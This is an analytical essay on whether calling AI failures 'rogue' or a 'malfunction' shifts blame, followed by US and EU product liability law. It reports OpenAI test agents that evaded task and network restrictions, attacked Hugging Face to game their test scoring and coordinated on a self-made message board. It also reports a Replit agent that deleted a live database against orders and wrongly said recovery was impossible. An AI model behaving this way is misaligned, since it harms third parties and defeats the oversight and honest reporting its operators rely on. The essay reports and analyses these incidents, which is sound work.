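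The summary of the record covers 64 days, from the first warning on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July. The order of events is correct, but two details make OpenAI look worse than it should. The run of tests that led to the attack stopped on 20 July, after 55 days, and the remaining nine days concern related models. The summary also lists about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, when staff decided not to stop the run. Those figures describe the message board that agents set up on 8 July, so staff weren't looking at anything on that scale when they made the decision.

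The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two members of METR, an AI testing organization, wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. It contains the best evidence for the opposite reading, that "rogue" describes something real. Each agent had instructions to use only one specified flaw and a warning that other approaches would fail. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but about 700 of them took part anyway. Of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

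A few agents declined to attack, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. OpenAI hadn't told any of them to attack or to refuse. The legal research group LawAI also notes that the agents seem to have acted "without express instruction by humans."

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had restricted the agents through the wording of the task and through network controls, and the agents got around both. Higgins's argument that "rogue" is the wrong word because nobody had restricted the agents from hacking therefore doesn't apply to this case, though it may apply to the agents that got into government databases.

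It is less clear whether the agents had aims that nobody gave them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat and still get credit. (OpenAI's July statement had said they were after the solutions.) Their final aim, a high score, came from OpenAI's training, but the method did not. Some agents then neglected their own tasks to work on whatever would help the group, so some of their intermediate aims came from other agents.

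Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. OpenAI's controls failed in May, June and July. Their best support is a later experiment in which the instructions and setup of the ordinary ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is a large effect, and OpenAI already had this safeguard, but it ran tens of thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, if the same factor applied to the 1,200 agents that used the message board, about a dozen would still have used it, and the board was started by a single agent.

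Their point about investigations is stronger. OpenAI and METR agreed that the outside researchers would study the agents' behavior, but not how it arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how effective OpenAI's own investigation was. METR didn't choose this scope to protect anyone, and it states the limits openly. Still, independent researchers examined what the agents did, while nearly everything the public knows about what managers did comes from OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying."

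"Rogue" therefore fairly describes agents that broke their instructions, but it describes the incident poorly because it covers what happened between 8 and 13 July and leaves out 27 June and 7 July. Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), covers those earlier dates without denying what the agents did.

### An algorithm, an employee and an agent

Three earlier cases involve different labels, and in only one of them did anybody call the AI rogue.

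Stanford's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms" for leaving nearly all medical residents off their 2020 vaccine list. MIT Technology Review published the algorithm, which was a single formula made of rules that people had written, with no machine learning. It added points for factors such as a worker's age and the infection rate in the worker's job and department. Residents are mostly young, and they rotate between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter into the formula.

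A committee had chosen all of those rules, and it could have found the problem by counting the residents on the list. The word "complex" suggested that nobody could have foreseen the result. The residents, who were treating Covid patients, had to wait. After the protests, Stanford promised to change the plan within days. The label doesn't seem to have protected the leaders for long, perhaps because the people it was meant to satisfy worked in the same building and could see who had been vaccinated.

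On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives with every question. It said the change violated company policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review. This explanation blames a person, so it is neither glitch framing nor rogue framing as critics of AI companies use the terms. It is a little like "human error" in Elish's accident histories, in that the product followed its instructions and the fault lies with an individual, whom xAI didn't name.

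In the same statement, xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, so the existing ones hadn't been strong enough. The company already had reason to know this, because in February an xAI co-founder had blamed another employee for a prompt change that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed individual employees for two incidents in three months, but its explanations also reflect on how it supervised them. Outsiders had no way to check who made the May change or why. Users of X got the false and inflammatory replies, and xAI announced no penalty for anyone.

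In the third case, reporters said an AI agent had gone rogue. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. PCMag's headline used the phrase "goes rogue." The agent produced text about having "panicked," but that text is weak evidence of the cause, just as Grok's "heartfelt apology" was weak evidence of xAI's plans.

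Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" rather than use the same excuse. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This separation is an ordinary precaution in software, and the company had sold the agent without it. Lemkin recovered the data despite the agent's message that this was impossible, and Masad offered him a refund.

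Here the press used "rogue," the word that critics dislike, and the company described a flaw in its product. Masad may have had commercial reasons. Replit's customers build software, and they would probably rather hear that a company has fixed its database settings than that its agent is uncontrollable. Critics tend to overlook that a firm that sells agents has a motive to avoid "rogue."

### What happened to OpenAI afterwards

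The words "rogue" and "misaligned" did not keep OpenAI from being investigated and sued. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues report that by early November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and individual attorneys general in four states were looking into the incident. California sued later that month. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) already treats the case as a success for corporate liability and worries more about AI agents that have no owner. Calling it a success is premature, because inquiries and a complaint aren't a judgment, and OpenAI may end up paying little or nothing.

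After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and stopped all work on it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributes these steps partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion, replace its credentials and work out what the agents had taken, which included four private code repositories.

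Public opinion on blame is harder to judge, because the national polls from these months measured trust and worry, not whom people blamed for the break-in. The closest, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. It also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

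After a summer of stories about rogue agents, more people were worried about "people using AI to do harm" than about the machines themselves. But that phrase brings to mind criminals and hostile governments more readily than a careless developer. A respondent could also distrust Altman and still think that nobody could have prevented the attack. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely changed. The incident doesn't seem to have shifted general attitudes much.

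Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in which about eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control. People could give that answer whether they blame a company for losing control or fear machines that nobody can control. A useful poll would have described the break-in and asked people to rate the responsibility of OpenAI, its agents and Hugging Face separately.

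### Why the cases can't settle the question

The OpenAI case is evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that calling an AI "rogue" lets its maker escape blame, since regulators and prosecutors weren't deterred. The word may still have reduced the blame somewhat. The incident happened only once, so nobody can know how many inquiries would have followed if every headline had said "OpenAI restarts tests after security alert, agents hack another company."

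There might even have been fewer, since security failures are common and most don't lead to Senate investigations. Judging by its web address, the announcement of the Senate inquiry mentioned the "existential risk" of AI products along with the hacking. This suggests that alarm about uncontrollable machines helped draw attention to the company, as the rival hypothesis about "rogue" predicts. But it is weak evidence, because a senator who was already worried about AI would have had reason to investigate under any headline.

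Comparing cases doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI faced more serious consequences than Replit, but its agents had attacked another company's systems, while Replit's had deleted one customer's data, which he got back. OpenAI was also the developer, deployer and user at once. In the pharmacy case, the AI company and the pharmacy could blame each other. OpenAI had few others to blame besides its own agents and the makers of the flawed software library, so it may have been unusually easy to hold responsible, whatever the press called the agents.

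Companies also choose their words based on what they know about an incident. A company that expects an investigation may avoid "glitch" because its lawyers know what the logs contain. If it then gets more blame than a company that expected no investigation and said "glitch," the contents of the logs are a more likely reason than the wording. Prahl and Goh (2021), in *"Rogue machines" and crisis communication*, studied how companies respond publicly when AI fails. Such research can show which explanations companies choose, but not how people would have reacted to the explanations they rejected.

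The sample of cases is also skewed. Almost every date that critics now use against OpenAI comes from documents that OpenAI published after another company had already announced the break-in. When a firm blames a harm on a glitch and releases no records, and no outside victim has its own records, nobody can compare the label with the decisions that led to the harm. If labels protect companies, they probably do so most often in such cases, which never become well enough known to study.

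## Product liability law: a departure from the design, or a bad design

In a press release, the word "malfunction" suggests that nobody is to blame, but it can have the opposite effect in an American product liability case, because a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a faulty product no matter how careful it was.

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Judges began to relax that requirement for products in the mid-twentieth century. In a 1944 California Supreme Court case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor argued that mass production had cut customers off from manufacturers, whose methods were often secret. The waitress had no way to find out what had gone wrong at the bottling plant. Lawfare traces strict product liability, under which even a careful manufacturer can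 owe compensation, to this reasoning.

Product law is mostly state law, and judges have made much of it. Many of them turn for guidance to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers called the American Law Institute. As Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, the Restatement isn't law, though courts often treat it almost like a statute. Its section 2 divides defects into three kinds:

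| Defect | Test | Does the maker's care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design | No |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | In effect, yes |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | In effect, yes |

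Some states judge designs by the older consumer-expectations test, from section 402A of the previous Restatement. Under this test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Other states, including California, let plaintiffs use either test. The consumer-expectations test can be easier for victims because they don't have to propose a better design.

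### One wrong dose, three claims

Suppose the toddler's family sues the AI company that built the pharmacy chatbot's model. A manufacturing defect makes one unit different from the rest, like a bottle with a hidden crack. But the pharmacy's chatbot ran on the same model as other customers' chatbots, and the company's tests had found the same failure before release. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that AI malfunctions are probably not manufacturing defects, because the whole product line has the flaw.

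The family would have a better claim of this kind if the company had designed a filter for dosing questions but a failed update had left it out of the pharmacy's version. That version would depart from its design. The family would still have to show that the missing filter led to the overdose, but the company couldn't defend itself by describing how carefully it normally handles updates.

In the original story the company never built a filter, so the family would argue that the design was bad. Courts weigh a design's risks against the cost of a safer one, though rarely with exact figures. With invented figures, the reasoning might go like this. In one year, parents ask the chatbot 5,000 questions about children's doses. The model ignores its instructions one time in fifty, so it answers 100 of them. One in twenty of those answers puts a child in hospital, at an average cost of $40,000:

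expected harm = 5,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × $40,000 = $200,000

A filter that caught 90% of these answers would prevent $180,000 of harm. Suppose it costs $50,000 to run and wrongly blocks 2,000 harmless questions, which a pharmacist then answers at $5 each. The total cost is $60,000, and the company would have trouble explaining why it left the filter out. A less accurate filter that blocked 30,000 harmless questions would cost $200,000, and a jury might think the company was right to leave it out.

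The family can propose the filter, or a rule that sends every question about a child to a pharmacist. It doesn't need to propose a model that never makes things up, an argument it would lose because any useful model sometimes does. If the company replies that the model performed as designed, it can no longer blame a malfunction and has to defend the design. Cooper and colleagues worried that firms could switch between these two excuses, but in court each excuse leads to a different claim against the firm.

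The family also has to show that the safer design would have prevented this overdose. If that design is a filter, an expert could test it on the father's question. Causation is harder to prove if the family's complaint is that the company tested too little, because nobody knows what more testing would have changed. Some scholars consider this a serious obstacle, but Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation once a plaintiff has strong evidence of carelessness.

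The warning claim depends on what the company told people. The father may have seen a line such as "AI can make mistakes," but that is much vaguer than "Do not use this chatbot for children's doses." The pharmacy may never have heard about the one-in-fifty failure rate, and might have added its own filter if it had. Some courts presume that people would have followed a proper warning. Even a good warning may not be enough, because under the Restatement's commentary a company can't just warn about a danger that it can reasonably design out of its product.

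Real plaintiffs have begun to make similar allegations. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that the chatbot's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. They also claim that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license. That claim treats the chatbot as the one that acted, as rogue framing does, but the parents are using it against the developer.

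### When nobody can find the fault

Sometimes an accident destroys the evidence of a defect. If a new car's steering locks on a straight road and the car burns out, nobody may ever find the broken part. Section 3 of the Restatement still allows a court to infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by other things. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine.

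It might help the toddler's family, because engineers often can't say why a model gave a particular wrong answer. But the AI company could reply that false answers don't ordinarily result from a defect, since even well-made language models give them. Saying "all models hallucinate" supports that reply. The word "malfunction" supports the family's case, and their lawyer could quote the company's press release if it had described the overdose that way.

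Ramakrishnan proposes a similar inference in negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. His main examples are extreme, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide or confirms a psychotic user's delusions. He reasons that such behavior suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

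His proposal would also cover cases that product liability law misses, since that law applies only to things a company sells or distributes. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so product liability law probably doesn't apply to that model's part in the break-in, but negligence law could.

Making it easier for victims to win could keep firms' decisions out of public view. A plaintiff who must prove negligence has to look for test results, internal warnings and arguments about release dates. If proof of a malfunction is enough, that search may never happen, and the company could pay damages without the public learning why it released the model. Companies would then be liable more often without being blamed much more. This could also hurt safety, since research cited by Ramakrishnan suggests that bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more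 than the damages do.

He still favors the inference. He thinks it is unfair to make a victim with a strong case spend more money for the public's benefit, and he expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of bad decisions because such evidence can increase the damages they win.

Liability may also discourage companies from testing. The one-in-fifty failure rate would probably be the family's best evidence, and a company that never ran the test wouldn't have produced that evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks lawsuits alone can't govern the most advanced AI, and he wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate the risks.

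### The "perfection tax"

Another objection, called the "perfection tax," is that strict liability for malfunctions would punish firms for trying to make AI safe. The argument starts from the idea that a malfunction is a departure from what the maker evidently intended.

An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical triggers. If it does so and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag hasn't malfunctioned, because it worked as intended. However, developers often define an AI safety measure by an outcome to avoid, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content." Whenever that outcome happens, the system has departed from its developer's intention, so every failure of the safety measure would count as a malfunction, even if the developer designed it well and nobody could have avoided the failure.

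If two companies' chatbots gave the same wrong dose for a child, and only the first company had programmed its chatbot never to recommend doses for children, the first company would be easier to sue even though it had tried to prevent the harm. Its chatbot departed from the intended design, so the company would have to pay without any proof of carelessness. A family suing the second company would need to show that a safer design was feasible.

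The proposed solution is for courts to return to asking whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expect, rather than whether it fell short of the developer's goal. People adequately warned of a danger don't expect a company to eliminate it completely, so a single failure wouldn't automatically count as a malfunction.

The tax might not arise. If Ramakrishnan is right that a flaw in the whole product line isn't a manufacturing defect, a failure shared by every copy of a model wouldn't bring this kind of strict liability. Courts could also distinguish between a goal and a design. An airbag maker hopes nobody will be hurt, but that hope isn't part of the blueprint. Similarly, "never recommend a dose for a child" could be the goal, while the trained model and its filters are the design. The distinction is harder to draw for AI, though, because a developer may put the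 goal into the model's instructions.

The second company could still be liable, since the family could argue that leaving out the rule was a bad design decision. That claim is harder to prove, so the objection has some force. But firms wouldn't necessarily be better off without safeguards, because a company with none would probably hurt more people and face more lawsuits.

A weakness of this solution is that people's expectations can fall. If everyone has heard that chatbots hallucinate, a company could argue that no sensible parent would have relied on the answer. The word "hallucination" might then reduce liability by making false answers seem normal, even if it misled nobody. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as an adequate warning. A parent who knows that chatbots sometimes make things up may still not know that this one ignores its safety instructions one time in fifty.

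Some scholars want to go much further and apply strict liability to AI harms in general, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or tame lions. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against this, calling such proposals a "siren song." Supporters of strict liability argue partly that it is difficult to prove a defect in a neural network made of billions of numbers. A malfunction inference would ease the same difficulty.

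### Whether a chatbot is a product

The three tests apply only if a court accepts that the chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app that imitated fictional characters, and he died by suicide in February 2024. She sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. They argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment's protection of speech blocked her claims.

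Florida follows the older section 402A, whose examples of products include cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over games and films that allegedly inspired killings. But a Florida trial court accepted that Lyft's app was a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for distracting a driver.

In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case drew a similar line. Character.AI was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app, but not as far as they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app." Garcia had complained about both:

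| Complaints about the design | Complaints about the content |
|---|---|
| The app didn't confirm users' ages | Sexual conversations |
| Users couldn't exclude indecent content | Characters' remarks about suicide |
| The app had no mechanism for reporting problems | |
| The company programmed the characters to behave like humans | |

The humanlike behavior included stuttering, saying "Uhm" and showing dots as if the character were typing. Several of the experiments tested whether people blame a developer less when its AI seems humanlike. In this lawsuit, the humanlike behavior was part of the case against the company.

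The judge also let Garcia's failure-to-warn claim go ahead, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. These rulings did not decide who was right, since a judge at this point in a lawsuit has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

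Design and content may be hard to separate. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of" the alleged design defects, but a lawyer could say the same about almost anything a chatbot produces. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He argues that an app's design is a form of expression, and that online services should never count as products.

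In the pharmacy case, the family would point to the missing filter, and the company would describe the wrong dose as information. The filter is a feature of the software, so the Florida judge's reasoning seems to favor the family. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had made a component of Character.AI, and Goldman warns that this could expose any company that supplies a model for other firms' chatbots to liability. That would help a family whose complaint is mainly against the AI company rather than the pharmacy.

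No jury heard the evidence in this suit. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it and four related ones. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts don't have to follow. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nevertheless treats it as confirmation that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to AI.

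Other courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2023, a California trial court held that social media platforms weren't products, although it allowed negligence claims against them. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's app was a product.

### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

The California decision matters because the main group of lawsuits over ChatGPT is in that state's courts. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. The family claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

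The suit identifies a possible alternative design that OpenAI already had. It alleges that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that such blocking was impossible. It could still argue that blocking would have worked badly for self-harm, since cutting off a distressed user could also be risky.

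The family also alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and went ahead although some of its safety researchers objected. These allegations about the firm's conduct support Ramakrishnan's prediction that plaintiffs will look for evidence of bad decisions even when they also have a strict liability claim. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI alleges that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which draws attention to the user rather than to a fault in the machine.

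Progress has been slow. In February 2026 a court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI proceed together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among them. The cases all concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still approving which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

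Plaintiffs are filing new suits faster than courts are issuing rulings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from one week in October.

Congress could spare the courts some of this work by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would give people a federal right to sue AI developers under principles taken from product liability. The bill would create a new claim, whereas California's section 1714.46 only removes the defense that the AI acted autonomously. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

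### The European Union's new rules

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines it as one, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write the directive's rules into their national law.

The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "9 December," but the 1985 directive covers only products that reached the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on the 9th. Officials corrected the date in May 2026 to close this gap.

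Article 7 has one test for defects, while the American Restatement has three. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The toddler's family wouldn't have to decide whether the wrong dose came from a departure from the design or from a bad design. Courts must consider the product's labelling, its foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it is meant for. The word "entitled" also leaves less room for the argument that everyone knows chatbots hallucinate, because people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect.

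The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. A father asking a pharmacy's chatbot about his child's medicine is surely a foreseeable use, but it is less clear that a wrong answer would be an obvious malfunction. Anyone can see that an exploding bottle has malfunctioned, while only a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose in a fluent sentence. The articles don't define the phrase, so courts will have to decide what it covers.

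Two other presumptions could help when a company keeps its records private. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

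Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, so a company might say that its AI was safe at first but learned something dangerous later. Under Article 11, manufacturers lose this defense if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, that is still within their control. Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. These rules would matter if a system like Tay, which users provoked into racist posts after its launch, injured somebody.

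The development-risk defense is more useful to a firm whose AI behaves unexpectedly. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. The AI company in the pharmacy case couldn't use this defense, because its own tests had revealed the problem. A developer whose agent did something entirely new might have a better chance, but calling the agent "rogue" or the event "unprecedented" wouldn't be enough, because suitable tests could have revealed the underlying flaw even if the event was the first of its kind. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defense or introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of products.

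The directive would also prevent some of the shifts in fault that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues measured among mock jurors. If the pharmacy put its own brand on the chatbot, it might count as a manufacturer alongside the AI company, and the family could collect the full sum from either. The companies couldn't pay less because someone else contributed to the harm, unless that person was the victim or someone the victim was responsible for. A two-year-old isn't responsible for his father, so the father's decision to trust the chatbot shouldn't reduce the child's compensation.

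However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they don't use purely for work, or loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. So Hugging Face couldn't have used these rules against OpenAI, and the store in the mock-juror experiment couldn't have used them to claim for the business records the AI deleted.

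"Malfunction" has a different legal role in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone was at fault.

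The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a similar duty. A pharmacy's chatbot might not count as high-risk, but if the model behind it was powerful enough, the model's developer could still have to report a child's serious overdose, whether or not it called the event a malfunction.

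## Law on the claim that the AI acted by itself

A company that told a court its AI "went rogue" would be making an autonomy defense, an argument that the AI caused the harm by itself and the company is therefore not liable. This isn't a legal defense in its own right, so the company's lawyers would have to use arguments that judges already recognize. They could argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that an independent act broke the chain of causation, or that the AI was like an employee acting outside the job. These arguments matter most in negligence cases, because a careful manufacturer can still owe compensation for a manufacturing defect.

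Suppose the painkillers the pharmacy's stocking agent bought from the unapproved wholesaler are contaminated. A customer takes some, falls ill, and sues both the pharmacy and the AI company that developed the agent.

### What "rogue" would have to mean in court

The customer has to prove that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to her illness. In California, a firm fails to take reasonable care if it creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, according to *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The AI company could reply that it had no reason to expect the purchase.

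Judges generally ask whether a firm could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact events, so a lot depends on how the lawyers describe the harm. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent with an unrestricted payment account might buy from a bad seller, which is why the pharmacy had a list of approved ones, even though nobody could have foreseen that the agent would choose this particular wholesaler at two in the morning. AI makes it harder to settle how general the description should be, because companies sell agents partly for their ability to find solutions that nobody thought of. If the company says that the agent's solution surprised it, the customer can reply that the company was selling that ability. The Assembly committee expects that AI systems will eventually take some actions that their owners didn't want and that can't be traced to anyone's design choice.

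The argument about an independent act concerns what happened after the firm's mistake. If a pharmacy leaves its back door unlocked and a thief steals and sells its painkillers, the pharmacy might still be liable to someone the drugs poison, because theft is the risk that locks guard against. It is much less likely to be liable if the thief finds a hammer inside and attacks a neighbor with it. Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant has to prove that a third party acted later, that a reasonable person would find the act highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm than the defendant's own carelessness was likely to cause.

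The AI company's argument would fail because the agent is its own product, not a third party. A carmaker likewise can't call its own brakes an independent cause of a crash. Even if a judge accepted the agent as a third party, the argument would still fail because bad painkillers are the kind of harm that careless buying risks causing. The company would have a better argument if a hacker had taken over the agent, since a hacker is a person acting independently of the company.

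Comparing the AI to an employee would probably hurt the company, though it looks like the more natural comparison. An employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee does on the job, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. The employer usually doesn't have to pay if the employee was pursuing a personal purpose. The Assembly committee wonders whether owners of "rogue AI" will claim that the systems acted outside the scope of their duties.

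Disobedience alone wouldn't show that an AI agent was acting for itself. A delivery driver who speeds against his employer's orders is still making deliveries, and the stocking agent was still restocking shelves. METR concluded that even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to get a high score on the test OpenAI had given them. Unlike a driver who leaves his route to visit a friend, an AI agent has no private life to pursue. When an employee does act for himself, the victim can at least sue him. A victim who could blame only the AI would get nothing, because an AI "doesn't carry liability insurance, doesn't have bank accounts," as the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025) puts it.

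### California's ban on the autonomy defense

That letter urged California's governor to sign a bill, AB 316, which became California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* and took effect in January 2026. Under the section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." Defendants can still present evidence on causation, on foreseeability and on the fault of "any other person or entity." In the case of the contaminated painkillers, the line would fall roughly here:

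| What a firm might argue | Does the section allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent chose the wholesaler by itself, so we aren't liable." | No |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would ignore the list." | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| "Something else made the customer ill." | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| "The pharmacy switched off the manager's approval." | Yes, as evidence of another firm's fault |
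| "The AI company never warned us that its agents ignore lists." | Yes, as evidence of another firm's fault |

The two arguments at the top of the table can rest on the same facts. The AI company's lawyer could drop the word "autonomously" and tell the jury that nobody could have foreseen the agent leaving the approved list in a real pharmacy, because it had never done so in 20,000 test purchases. The jurors would still hear about a machine that suddenly did something strange.

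The permitted version is harder to win with, because it depends on what the company knew or should have known. The customer's lawyer can demand the test records and question the people who designed the tests. Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If an agent makes no errors in a series of independent tests, its true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about:

3 ÷ number of tests = 3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.015%

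If pharmacies use the agent for a million orders a year, as many as 150 could go to unapproved sellers, so the company should have foreseen that a few might. Skipping the tests wouldn't help the company either, because the standard is what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

Some legislators originally wanted the bill to do more. The Assembly analysis, from May 2025, quotes another committee's prediction that defendants would argue an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose." TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and so risk imposing strict liability. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) read the bill more narrowly, saying that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case and defendants could still rebut it. On 2 September the Senate amended the bill to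 clarify which defenses and evidence remain available, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The aim quoted in the Assembly analysis therefore no longer describes the law.

The remaining ban is modest. It should stop a company from arguing that its AI agent was a third party that broke the chain of causation, or an employee acting outside the job, provided judges recognize these arguments as versions of the autonomy defense. The wording leaves some room for dispute because the section also preserves "any other affirmative defense," which normally includes an independent later cause. A lawyer might also argue that the chatbot is an "entity" with its own share of the fault, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would undo the ban.

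The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defense successfully, and the Assembly committee doubted that anyone had tried it in California. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the defense even without the section. Another Senate committee warned that the section might help plaintiffs win and lead to more lawsuits, while the Children's Advocacy Institute, which sponsored the bill, expected fewer motions and appeals. A search found no ruling that applies the section, but one may exist, because trial judges' orders can be hard to find.

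The institute compares the section to the rule that a negligent owner of a dangerous dog can't blame the dog, but this comparison makes the section sound stronger than it is. California makes owners pay for most dog bites even if the dog had never bitten anyone before, whereas a person harmed by an AI still has to prove carelessness, a defect or some other ground for liability.

However, the section applies to every firm in the supply chain. The pharmacy can't use the autonomy defense either, even if it had no way of seeing how the agent worked. Baker Botts advises such firms to check what their contracts say about who pays and to keep records of testing and monitoring, because both will matter more now that a firm can't simply blame the AI.

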